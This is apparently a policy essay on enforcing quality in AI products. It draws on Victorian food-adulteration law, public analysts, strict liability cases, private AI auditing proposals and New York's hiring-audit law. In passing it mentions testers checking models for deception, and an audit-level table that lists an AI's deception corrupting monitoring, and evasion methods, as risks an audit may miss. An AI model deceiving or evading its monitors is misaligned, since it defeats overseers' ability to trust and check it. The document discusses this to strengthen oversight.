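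Each check cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. That is low enough for deciding whom to investigate, but a court could not convict on a test that might wrongly flag 7 honest sellers in 100.

The method works only if the tester has the advertised model's weights. Anyone can download the two models in the study, but the weights of most leading commercial models are secret. This is another argument for depositing weights with a referee, who could run the check on answers that an officer had saved.

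Some deployers may themselves have been sold a substitute. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial resellers that claimed to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Their products often behaved differently from the official ones, and some showed signs of being other models.

### A test in March and a hearing in September

Suppose an AI maths tutor is again subject to the 1% limit, and 22 or more wrong answers in 1,000 lead to a charge. On 9 March an officer asks 1,000 questions and finds 31 wrong answers. The officer lodges a hash of the transcript that day, sends the company a copy, and orders it to preserve the tested version. The company updates the tutor on 14 April, and the magistrates hear the case on 15 September.

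The company should be free to make the update, because pupils should not have to use a bad tutor while the case is pending. At the hearing, it may show that the new version gets only 5 questions in 1,000 wrong. That might reduce the fine, but it would not be a defence, just as a grocer charged over coffee he sold in March could not defend himself by showing that he sold good coffee in September.

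The company cannot plausibly blame bad luck, because a tutor exactly at the limit would get 31 or more answers wrong less than once in 10 million tests. The company might argue instead that something unusual happened on 9 March, such as a server fault. The referee cannot settle that from the transcript, so he or she asks the preserved version 1,000 new questions.

If the preserved version gets 28 wrong, the case is very strong. If it gets 9 wrong, the court should not simply add the results together, because that is fair only when both tests measured the same product. If two tests of the same product found 40 wrong answers in total, a split as uneven as 31 and 9 would occur only about once in 1,500 times. The referee would need to check the preserved files against the deposited hash. A mismatch would mean the company had preserved the wrong files. A match would mean that either the company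 had registered one version and sold another, or the fault lay in the systems that ran the tutor. In every case, pupils would still have received the wrong answers.

The company may have kept nothing. If it received the order in March, the court should accept the officer's certificate, just as a Victorian seller could not block a case by refusing his part of the sample. If the officer did not send the order until June, the missing version would be the officer's fault, and the court should give the company the benefit of any doubt that a second test could have resolved.

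A deployer may have no control over any of this. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own service on 20 April 2026, and Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. If the tutor had used that model, its deployer would have lost access five days before the hearing, even if it had moved to Amazon's service.

The referee could avoid much of this trouble by testing early. If an officer's result passed the threshold, the referee could buy access in the same week, before the company knew about the first test, and ask another 1,000 questions. Sometimes the referee would pay for a second test in a case that never reached court. But the magistrates would have two independent results from March, neither of which depended on what the company had kept.

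## Who does the testing, and who pays them

Two results from the same week are strong evidence only if the officer and the referee are competent and have no reason to please the seller. Section 10 of the 1875 Act dealt with the public analyst's competence and loyalties, but much less with the people who employed him.

### Appointing the analyst

Local authorities chose the analysts: vestries and district boards in most of London, courts of quarter sessions in the counties, and borough councils in the larger towns. Section 10, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, required an analyst to have "competent knowledge, skill, and experience". Authorities could no longer appoint anyone with a direct or indirect interest in a food or drug business in the same place. The Local Government Board, the central department that oversaw local authorities, had to approve each appointment and could ask for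 proof of competence.

The Board also had to approve dismissals, so a council that disliked its analyst's certificates could not dismiss him on its own. The council could still send him fewer samples, which would cut his income if it paid him by the sample.

The Act was weaker on whether an authority had to appoint an analyst. It said that an authority that had never had one "may" make an appointment "as soon as convenient", and used "shall" only for when a post fell vacant or the Board required an appointment. A town that had done without an analyst since 1860 could continue without one until the Board intervened. The Act also did not oblige anyone to take samples. Analysts had to report every quarter on how many articles they had tested, the results and their pay, and the Board received a copy each year. The Board could see from these reports which districts were idle, but it could only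 order them to appoint an analyst, not to give him any work.

Section 10 of the Act did not define competence. Some early analysts had little experience of food, and their standards varied between districts, as the quarrels over milk showed.

The ban on food traders also had a large gap, because it covered the analyst but not the members of the authority, many of whom kept shops. In one London district, magistrates convicted eight members of the authority on the evidence of its own inspector. A committee then took control of prosecutions. In a district like that, guilty sellers could escape because nobody brought a case, even if the analyst was honest and his certificates were accurate.

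### The power to act in default

In 1899 the UK Parliament required every local authority to appoint a public analyst and to have its officers take samples. If an authority failed to enforce the Acts, and the failure affected consumers or farmers generally, the Local Government Board or the Board of Agriculture could send an officer to do the work and charge the authority for it, so neglecting the work no longer saved ratepayers money. The authority could not dispute the charge, because the Board's order was conclusive on both the failure and the cost.

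The two Boards could also send their own officers to buy food anywhere. They divided each sample into four parts instead of three, and the extra part went to the Board. The local authority paid the analyst's fee, received the result and had the same duty to prosecute as if it had taken the sample itself. A committee of shopkeepers would have found it harder to drop such a case quietly, since a government department knew the result.

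Local testing makes less sense for AI than it did for milk. An AI homework tutor is much the same product in Leeds as in Bristol, and England has 333 local authorities, most of which would repeat each other's work. A national tester would avoid this, and the directors of AI companies are unlikely to sit on its board as grocers sat on vestries. But a government may want a company's investment, or use its products, and no higher authority could step in if the national tester was too lenient with the company.

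The 1875 Act partly solved this problem by letting customers prosecute without relying on the local committee. If the law let a consumer group with money and expert staff order an official test of an AI product and prosecute on the result, the group could use this right much more effectively than Victorian shoppers did.

### What makes a tester competent

Public analysts must now hold the Mastership in Chemical Analysis (MChemA) under regulations from 2013. The Food Standards Agency's *Post Implementation Review of the Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations* (2025) recommended keeping the regulations. The agency knew of no other country with a similar requirement for analysts who interpret results and give an opinion on whether food is lawful.

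One testing firm, Minton Treharne and Davies, told the agency that the examination is so demanding because an analyst often has no single limit to compare a result with. In those cases the analyst must weigh several factors, decide whether the food complies with the law and be ready to defend that opinion in court. The certificate can still stand as evidence on its own, so mistakes in it can be serious.

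A strict qualification also makes a profession fragile. An average of zero newly qualified analysts and food examiners (who do the microbiological work) were appointed in England each year from June 2018 to June 2023. Minton Treharne and Davies blamed a shortage of posts and heavy workloads rather than the difficulty of the examination. The agency proposes to accept qualifications from countries with which Britain has trade agreements, if it and the Royal Society of Chemistry judge them equivalent. Another respondent recalled that an audit in Scotland had found local authorities with no public analyst, although Parliament had made the appointment a duty more than a century earlier.

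AI testing has no established equivalent of the MChemA. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes standard training and accreditation for AI auditors as still at an early stage. An examination for AI analysts would need to cover sampling, statistics, preserving evidence and the law. It could hardly cover maths teaching, banking and medicine as well, so analysts would have to rely on specialists to mark an AI product's answers in those fields. To avoid a shortage of qualified analysts like the one in food testing, the law could require the qualification only of the person who signs the certificate.

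The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements, including on impartiality, for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. A body could meet these requirements without being able to measure how often an AI product fails.

### Who tests AI now

Probably only a few hundred people work full-time on testing the most advanced AI models for safety, mainly at government institutes and non-profits, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. METR, a leading non-profit evaluator, had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by AI models, had 15 to 20.

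These testers depend heavily on the companies. Each company takes part voluntarily and negotiates its own confidential contract, which can let it influence when the test takes place, what it covers and what the testers publish. Company reports sometimes do not name the evaluator. A tester who embarrasses a company may not get early access to its next model. A Victorian grocer, by contrast, could not lawfully turn away an inspector who had caught him before.

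In December 2025 eight organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the findings.

When companies share private information with testers, the tests mostly cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception by the model. Such tests would not reveal that a bank's chatbot misquotes its overdraft charges. Academics, consumer groups such as Which? and occasionally regulators, such as the Dutch authority that tested chatbots' voting advice, check for everyday errors like this. They can usually test without permission, but they have no right to see the company's records.

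Academics can see more when an organisation invites them in. Kim and colleagues tried their method on a large private firm's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed the people responsible for each tool and examined how it was built as well as what it produced. The method is meant to help an organisation improve, so it suits a willing organisation better than one with something to hide.

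### A plan for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a much larger profession of private auditors, who would examine the leading AI companies under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors would prevent any one institution from having too much power over AI. The plan has four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit can justify.

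| Level | Length | What the auditors see | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Parts of the system's internals, company records and staff | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and faults in areas they did not sample |
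| 3, high | Several years | All models, relevant records and staff | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Only the first level was achievable in January 2026, though the paper predicted that the second would be achievable by the middle of the year. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

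The proposed independence rules go further than section 10. Lead auditors could not own shares directly in a company they audit, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. An audit firm should also avoid relying on one client for much of its income. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but such a cap may be impossible to meet in a market with so few large AI companies. A total ban on people with industry ties would also be impractical, because many experts hold shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would let such people work on narrow technical questions if they disclosed their holdings.

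A separate body would "audit the auditors" and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen American company auditors since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It would do roughly what the Local Government Board did for analysts, and would also check the auditors' work.

Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that could expect to win some of these contracts, so its case for private auditors over public ones deserves some caution. Cost is also a problem for ordinary products, because even an audit at the lowest level could cost more than a small company earns from its AI maths tutor. By contrast, one person can mark the 1,000 answers in an officer's test in about 17 hours, at a minute each. Audits are suited to examining how a developer trains and guards its models, and test purchases to checking what customers receive.

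### How independent is independent?

An auditor who takes no money from the company can still share its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under test, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

On the first question, a company that reviews its own system gets 0, a second team within the company gets 1, and an outside firm that the company hires and pays gets 2. Only an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets 3. A public analyst would normally get 3, since the local authority appointed and paid him and the officer could compel a sale. But the analyst in the London district whose authority had eight convicted members would also get 3 if the grader checked only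 who paid him, so the grader would also have to check who sat on the authority.

The second question matters when a language model marks the answers. Suppose two models each miss a certain kind of mistake 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time. If they always fail together, both will miss it 10% of the time, so the second model catches no additional mistakes of that kind.

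Real models fall in between. For two markers with the same miss rate p, the chance that both miss is p² + rp(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their failures. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven families of models provided only about two independent opinions. By the standard formula, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8r) independent ones, so two opinions imply a correlation of about 0.44. Two models with that correlation would both miss the mistake about 5% of the time, five times as often as two that fail independently. The judges in the experiment were rating text rather than auditing products, so the figure is only a rough guide.

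An officer who tests an AI tutor should avoid marking its answers with a model from the same developer, and adding several similar models will not help much. An ordinary calculator program, which shares none of the tutor's training, can check many sums, and a teacher can check the rest.

Under the lowest-grade rule, a regulator-appointed auditor gets 0 overall if they use the company's own model and rely on the system's account of itself. This is a useful reminder not to trust an auditor on the strength of a title. The rule is also rather crude, as Ghanem and Al-Bander partly concede, because a 2 on one question may not be as good as a 2 on another.

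The calculations assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, a firm paid by the company reports 90%, and an auditor appointed by a regulator reports all of them. Nobody has measured these rates for AI audits. New York City, however, has tried a law that relies on auditors and lets those being audited pay them.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York's Local Law 144 has restricted software that employers use to select or score job applicants. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and candidates have received notice. The auditor must be independent. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that this excludes anyone who helped make, distribute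 or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in a company that did.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the New York law sets no pass mark, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

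Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose it advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 40 applicants who did not give their sex. If 30 of those were women and 10 were men, the true ratio is 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often have hidden a ratio below 0.8. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and that different test data can produce very different results.

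Few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though the law doesn't cover all such software. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers checked had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates.

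Nobody can tell how many of the others were breaking the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human decisions, and that employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A missing audit may therefore mean either a breach or that the employer has decided the law does not apply, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title. An employer that receives an unfavourable audit has an obvious reason to decide that the law does not apply. In the 13 different reports the search found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but if employers with worse results kept them private, this is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair.

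The city keeps no public collection of the audits. Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them on company websites, where new audits sometimes replaced old ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. The quarterly reports that analysts made under the 1875 Act avoided this problem.

Enforcement was poor too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the staff made test calls to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls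 went to the wrong place. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Who paid the auditors does not explain all these problems. Even a perfectly honest auditor could not have supplied the missing pass mark or made employers admit that the law covered them. Employers' control over the process matters more. An employer in New York can decide whether it needs an audit, choose the auditor and put the result where few people will look. A grocer with the same control could have hired his own analyst and displayed the certificate only if it was favourable.

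### Three ways to pay

Having the audited company pay costs the taxpayer least, but it is also most likely to produce lenient audits, because even an auditor whose fee is fixed in advance may hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A regulator could reduce the danger by choosing the auditor, setting the fee and billing the company. But a fixed bill would be hard on small deployers, and a company should not be able to prevent a test purchase by failing to pay for it.

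A levy on the industry separates the payment from any particular test. If AI products earned £10 billion a year in Britain, a levy of 0.1% of sales would raise £10 million, enough for 500 tests at £20,000 each. Because the levy is proportional to sales, a small tutor company would pay very little. The companies would still have a common interest in keeping the rate low, so they should not control the fund. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. They do not recommend any one funding model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

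Local rates paid for the officers and analysts under the 1875 Act, and section 26 put the fines from an authority's own prosecutions towards these expenses. At the maximum fee of 10s 6d, a £20 fine would have paid for 38 analyses, but the 40s fines that magistrates imposed in East Ham would each have paid for fewer than four, so an authority could not expect to make money from prosecutions. An AI regulator might make money if courts set fines large enough to trouble a big company, so the fines should go to the Treasury rather than to the regulator.

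Public money keeps the tester independent of the seller but not of the politicians who set the budget. Payment by the sample makes this dependence worse. Minton Treharne and Davies told the Food Standards Agency that laboratories' income had depended on the number of samples and tests, so when authorities sent fewer samples, there was less money for qualified staff. An AI laboratory would need a fixed annual budget to keep its experts through a year with little testing.

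The best arrangement is probably for AI companies to pay a levy, set by Parliament for several years at a time, to a public body that chooses which products to test and who tests them. The companies would then pay for the tests without choosing the testers, and a minister who wanted to protect a company could not simply stop the funding.

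## Guilt without intent in British food law

An honest analyst could establish what was in the milk, but the seller might still answer that he had known nothing about it. Whether that answer helped him depended on the charge, because the 1875 Act had two main offences with different rules. A seller who had been careful could escape conviction for the more serious one. Short accounts often omit this distinction and describe the Act simply as a strict liability law.

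### One rule for poison, another for water

Section 5 gave a defence to sellers charged under section 3 with selling food that someone had made injurious to health by mixing something into it. A seller could escape conviction by proving that he had not known of the mixing and could not reasonably have discovered it. As the Irish Statute Book gives the section, the defence covered only the sale, so the person who had mixed in the harmful ingredient could not use it.

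Section 6 created the lesser offence of selling food that was not what the customer had asked for. It had no equivalent of the defence in section 5, so a grocer could be guilty even if he had been honest and careful.

A shopkeeper who unknowingly sold poisonous sweets therefore had a defence that a shopkeeper who unknowingly sold watered milk did not. The penalties explain most of the difference, since a second offence under section 3 could mean prison, and Parliament was readier to fine a blameless seller than to imprison one. Oddly, though, nothing in the Act stopped an officer from charging the seller of poisonous sweets under section 6 instead, because such sweets are not of the quality that a customer demands. The case would be easier to prove, but the officer would give up the chance of a heavier penalty.

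### How the judges read section 6

Victorian judges could accept ignorance of the facts as a defence to a criminal charge. In *Sherras v De Rutzen* (1895), the High Court quashed the conviction of a publican who had served a police constable he reasonably believed to be off duty. Mr Justice Wright said that courts should presume that every offence requires a guilty mind, unless the wording of the statute or its subject showed otherwise. One of his exceptions, which fitted food cases well, was for acts that are "not criminal in any real sense" but that Parliament has banned in the public interest.

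The forerunner of those cases was R v Woodrow (1846). An excise officer found that tobacco in a Great Yarmouth shop was one-seventh sugar, molasses and similar matter by weight. The tobacconist had bought it in that state and could not reasonably have known it was adulterated. Two local courts cleared him, but the Court of Exchequer held that his ignorance was no defence. Baron Parke thought the public would suffer more if officers had to prove knowledge in every case. Chief Baron Pollock added that a trader who could not test his tobacco could get a guarantee from his supplier.

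Singer (1989), in *The Resurgence of Mens Rea*, a history of strict criminal liability, argues that lawyers have made too much of Woodrow. The statute protected the tobacco tax, not public health, the judges accepted a smaller fine than the £200 it set, and no court cited the case again for about fifty years. These are good reasons not to treat Woodrow as the source of the later law. But people still use Parke's argument to defend strict liability, and Pollock's guarantee closely resembles the written warranty in section 25 of the 1875 Act.

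In Betts v Armstead (1888), the Queen's Bench settled that a seller could be guilty under section 6 of the 1875 Act even if he did not know that his goods fell short of what the Act required. The decision is hard to fault, because Parliament had provided a defence of ignorance in section 5 for the injurious-mixing offences but not for section 6.

The next cases were mostly about who counted as the seller. In *Hotchin v Hindmarsh* (1891), the local foreman of a dairy company had supplied watered milk and argued that the prosecutor should have charged his employers. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, held that a person who hands the article to the customer sells it, even if it belongs to someone else.

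In Brown v Foot (1892), a servant had watered the milk against his employer's orders, and the court held the employer liable. If such orders had been a defence, any dairyman could have avoided liability by giving them. An officer could therefore charge either the servant who had handed over the milk or the employer who had profited from it, and neither could use the other's guilt as a defence.

Employers could also be convicted for what their staff did under the law on trade descriptions. In Coppen v Moore (1898), a shopkeeper had told his branches not to name a place of origin when they sold breakfast hams, but his salesmen sold American ham as Scotch. Six judges upheld his conviction. According to the High Court's *Nottingham City Council v Wolverhampton and Dudley Breweries* (2003), which reviews these cases, the 1887 Act behind the charge allowed a defence that amounted to due diligence.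 Parliament did not copy that defence into section 6 when it amended the food laws in 1899.

Parker v Alder (1899) shows how harsh section 6 could be. Alder had contracted to deliver milk in London. He put pure milk on a train at his local station, and an unknown person added 9% water during the journey. Lord Russell, by then Lord Chief Justice, held that the offence was absolute, so Alder was liable for what arrived in London. He added that if Alder really was innocent, nobody should have prosecuted him, and that any fine should have been nominal. *Hin Lin Yee and Another v. HKSAR* (2010), a Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal judgment that traces this line of cases across several countries, notes that a leading English textbook calls the decision "notorious".

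In Pearks, Gunston and Tee v Ward (1902), the High Court held that a company could commit the offence under section 6. Mr Justice Channell reasoned that Parliament had considered the conduct so important to prevent that it banned it outright, whatever the seller knew or intended. A company has no mind of its own, so an offence that requires no guilty mind is much easier to prove against it.

### The written warranty

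A careful retailer's main defence was section 25, which protected a seller who had a written warranty, had no reason to doubt it and had sold the goods unchanged. He still had to pay the prosecutor's costs unless he had given notice that he would use the defence. If he had no warranty and the magistrates convicted him, section 28 let him sue his supplier for breach of contract and recover the fine and his costs (Irish Statute Book).

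In Pain v Boughtwood (1890), a grocer had sold milk that was missing 28% of its original fat, without knowing that anyone had skimmed it. The judges treated a written warranty as the proper answer to a complaint of unfairness. They said he should have obtained one and handed it to the inspector, who could then have pursued whoever had committed the fraud.

Singer concludes from section 25 and cases like this one that the Act did not impose truly strict liability, because a retailer who didn't ask for a warranty had either taken an avoidable risk or preferred not to know what he was selling. This argument works for the grocer, but not for Alder. A warranty could not have protected Alder, because section 25 required the seller to pass the milk on unchanged, and someone had watered his on the train. A warranty also could not have protected the employer in Brown v Foot if his servant added the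 water after the milk reached the dairy.

The defence also favoured traders who could make their suppliers sign contracts. In 1896 the High Court reversed the conviction of Spiers and Pond, a large catering firm, over its milk. The firm had a supply contract that promised pure, new milk in the same state as it came from the cow, and it had told customers that it would not guarantee the milk. A shopkeeper who bought a few pounds of butter at a time could not demand such a contract, and he could rarely afford to sue his supplier under section 28. An MP had told the Commons in 1875 that legal costs practically prevented retailers from recovering their losses from wholesalers.

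A Commons select committee of the mid-1890s complained that small retailers paid the fines while wholesalers escaped. If the retailer had no warranty, the case usually stopped with him. If he had one, the magistrates discharged him, and the officer had to start a new prosecution against the supplier for giving a false warranty.

In 1899 the UK Parliament tried to make the warranty defence harder to abuse and suppliers easier to reach. A retailer who wanted to rely on a warranty now had seven days from receiving the summons to send the prosecutor a copy, name the supplier and tell the supplier that he planned to use it. If the warranty came from abroad, he also had to prove that he had taken reasonable steps to check it and had believed it. A prosecutor could bring the case against the supplier in the district where the officer had bought the food, rather than in the supplier's own district.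 A supplier could be fined up to £100 for a third false warranty.

The 1899 Act was still more lenient with suppliers than with retailers. A supplier who had given a false warranty could avoid conviction by proving that he had reason to believe it was true. Magistrates had to convict a retailer without a warranty even if he proved that he had reason to believe his butter was genuine.

In a 1910 case from Fulham, described in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*, a magistrate held a milk wholesaler to this test. The retailer had sold the milk as he received it, and it was already bad when it reached Paddington Station, so officials prosecuted the wholesale company over its warranty. The magistrate said the company should have taken every reasonable precaution to justify its belief, and had not. The farmer had never signed her contract, so the company had no warranty of its own to rely on.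 It had also let the churns travel unlocked, and someone had probably tampered with one on the way.

Even retailers with a written warranty could not be sure it would protect them. In the early 1900s the courts changed their position on whether one warranty could cover a long supply contract or whether each churn needed its own label. A milk seller named Roberts had a warranty that protected him on the day of the sale, but a new judgment had made it useless by the time of the hearing. The magistrate said he could only follow the judgment, and fined Roberts £3 with 23s costs after hearing of his previous convictions (Wellcome Library).

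Health officers had less sympathy for the trade. The Wellcome Collection's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for West Ham* argued that section 25 contained "ample protection for the careful retailer" and that it was not unjust to hold a milk seller liable for damage that ordinary care would have prevented. This argument fit the case of the unlocked churns in Fulham, but it applied less well to a retailer like Roberts, who had the document the courts had required before they changed the requirement.

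### The caterpillar in the peas

Later food Acts kept the section 6 offence but added to the defences. By 1955, a seller could escape conviction by proving that someone else had caused the fault and that he had used all due diligence. This defence helped a shop that sold a bad tin, but not a manufacturer with nobody else to blame.

Smedleys v Breed (1974) began when a Dorset woman opened a tin of Smedleys peas from Tesco and found a green caterpillar of much the same size, colour and density as the peas. Canning had sterilised it, so it was harmless. Smedleys had produced about 3.5 million tins that season and received four complaints about foreign matter. The magistrates accepted that the company had taken all reasonable care, but convicted it and fined it £25.

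The company appealed to the House of Lords, relying on a later version of the 1875 exception for foreign matter that got into food unavoidably. The judges held that taking reasonable care was not enough to make the caterpillar's presence unavoidable. It was avoidable because a worker on the sorting line could have spotted this caterpillar and picked it out, even though no system of inspection could have caught every one. The judges upheld the conviction, but Viscount Dilhorne doubted that the prosecution had served any useful purpose and pointed out that an authority does not have to prosecute every offence it can prove.

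Section 21 of the Food Safety Act 1990 introduced a general due diligence defence. Anyone accused of selling food that is not what the customer demanded can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. The defence also covers the actions of employees, so an employer has to show that it supervised them properly. Smedleys would have had a good chance of avoiding conviction under this defence.

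The 1990 Act also makes the defence easier to prove for a business that neither prepared nor imported the food. A shop selling another firm's brand must prove that the fault was someone else's and that it did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that it was committing an offence. A shop selling food under its own name must prove that it made reasonable checks or could reasonably rely on its supplier's checks. This is fairer than the old warranty because a retailer can defend itself with evidence of what it did, even if its supplier would not have signed a warranty.

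A due diligence defence can also make it fairer to prosecute firms higher up the chain. In a 2003 case about weak whisky and gin in a Nottingham pub, the prosecutor wanted to charge the brewery that owned the pub and the spirits. The prosecutor's barrister argued that the owner is sometimes at fault rather than the bar staff, and that an owner who was not at fault could use the defence in section 21 (High Court of Justice).

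### Should a careful seller be guilty?

The best argument for strict liability is Baron Parke's, that it is impractical to make officers prove what a seller knew. The food Act of 1860 had failed partly for this reason, and judges still accept the point. In Hin Lin Yee, Mr Justice Ribeiro said that a prosecutor could very rarely prove that the seller of an unfit medicine knew it was unfit. But the argument justifies only the part of section 6 that spares the prosecutor from proving knowledge. It gives no reason to deny a defence to a seller who can prove that he was careful. Section 5 had allowed that defence since 1875, in cases about far more dangerous food.

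Defenders of strict liability reply that the penalties are small. The American law professor Francis Sayre gave these offences their usual name, "public welfare offenses", in 1933. Open Casebook's *Public Welfare Offenses (Sayre)* lists a small penalty and the lack of moral condemnation among their typical features. The British judge Lord Reid admitted that it could seem unjust to convict a butcher who could not have known his meat was bad, but called this "a comparatively minor injustice" that gave customers some protection.

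In *Strict Liability* (1975), Hogan discusses Alphacell, a company that magistrates had fined £20 because blocked pumps let polluted water run into a river. The company took the case to the House of Lords, which cost far more than the fine, and lost. When Hogan telephoned its solicitors to ask why it had bothered, they said the directors felt the conviction was unjust because they believed they had done everything anyone could reasonably expect. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the conviction can hurt more than the fine.

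Penalties also tend to grow. The 1899 Act raised the maximum under section 6 to £100 for a third offence and allowed up to three months in prison. But Parliament let courts imprison only someone whose "personal act, default, or culpable negligence" had caused the offence (UK Parliament). A court could therefore fine Alder for water that a stranger had added, but could not jail him. By 1990 the maximum was two years in prison, and the accused had the due diligence defence.

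Another argument is that sellers can do more about the risk than customers can. The US Supreme Court relied on it in 1943 when it upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the general manager of a company that had shipped adulterated drugs, although he had no personal connection with the shipments. Holt (1999), in *An Examination of Strict Criminal Liability*, quotes the court's reasoning that Congress preferred to put the hardship on people with "at least the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a helpless public. A British judge made the same point about a butcher in 1910, saying that the butcher's knowledge does not affect the public because "it is the unsound meat which poisons them".

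This is persuasive when the seller really can reduce the risk. In 1963 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for many Commonwealth countries, made that condition a test. Judges may infer that Parliament meant to punish people without fault only if those people can do something to make a breach less likely, such as inspecting, supervising or improving their methods. Otherwise, the person convicted is merely "a luckless victim". The Fulham churns suggest how Alder's case could pass this test, though it seems to fail at first, because a supplier who is liable for whatever happens on the railway has a reason to buy locks.

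But if locking churns was a reasonable precaution, a rule that required only reasonable care would also have given him a reason to do it. Strict liability adds something only if it leads sellers to do more than a court would demand under that rule. Hogan doubts that it can, and says there is no known way of teaching someone not to make a reasonable mistake twice.

Strict liability can make people more careful where one person depends on another's work. An employer can truthfully say that he hired a competent manager and believed that all was well. If that is enough for an acquittal, he has little reason to ask more questions. Mr Justice Devlin argued in 1951 that strict liability leads people to keep their organisations "up to the mark". It could also encourage a firm to find precautions that no court would have thought of.

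The size of the fine makes it hard to use both arguments together, because fines small enough to make a blameless conviction tolerable will often be too small to make a large firm more careful. If Smedleys had paid £25 for each of the four complaints, the total would have been £100 for 3.5 million tins. A company thinking only about fines would not have spent more than that on better sorting, though the bad publicity may have worried it more.

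Judges have often trusted officials not to bring unfair cases. A judge in Woodrow expressed this trust, and Lord Russell's remark about Alder and Viscount Dilhorne's about the caterpillar were similar. Yet officials had prosecuted all three defendants. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal calls reliance on this discretion "less than satisfactory". This criticism seems right, because an honest seller should not have to depend on an officer's good sense.

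Strict liability is also supposed to make trials quick and cheap. Magistrates can hear a case faster if the seller has no defence to argue. But Parliament seldom states whether an offence requires a guilty mind, and Hogan complains that few areas of criminal law have produced so much litigation. Clearer drafting would solve that problem whichever rule Parliament chose.

### Making the accused prove care

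Most of these difficulties come from assuming that the law must either require the prosecutor to prove a guilty mind or leave the seller no defence. In R v Sault Ste Marie (1978), a case about a city and a polluted river, Canada's Supreme Court adopted a middle course. For regulatory offences, the prosecutor normally has to prove only that the prohibited act happened. The accused can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care. Canadian lawyers call this "strict liability" and use "absolute liability" for offences that allow no such defence.

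Several English judges had wanted something similar but thought Woolmington ruled it out, because that 1935 case had established that the prosecution must prove guilt. Mr Justice Dickson, who wrote the Canadian judgment, found it ironic that courts should use a principle that protects the accused to deny them any defence. New Zealand's judges followed Canada and added that the accused usually knows far better than the prosecutor how the breach happened and what anyone did to prevent it. In Britain, Parliament adopted much the same position for food in the 1990 Act.

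Australia's High Court adopted a version more favourable to the accused. In a 1985 case, a man with heroin hidden in his suitcase faced a possible life sentence. The court held that the accused need only point to evidence of an honest and reasonable belief, which the prosecutor must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt. That seems right when the penalty is so severe. In a food case, it would bring back much of the old difficulty, because the dairy holds the evidence about its own precautions.

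Hogan objects that the middle course makes the accused prove innocence, and that prosecutors will stop trying to prove anything worse than carelessness, so courts will treat careless and callous sellers alike. Parliament can meet the second objection by keeping a separate, heavier penalty for sellers whose fault the court has actually found, as it did in 1899. The first objection has no complete answer, because an honest trader who keeps poor records may fail to prove that he was careful, and the court will convict him. He is still better off than Alder, whose care was no defence.

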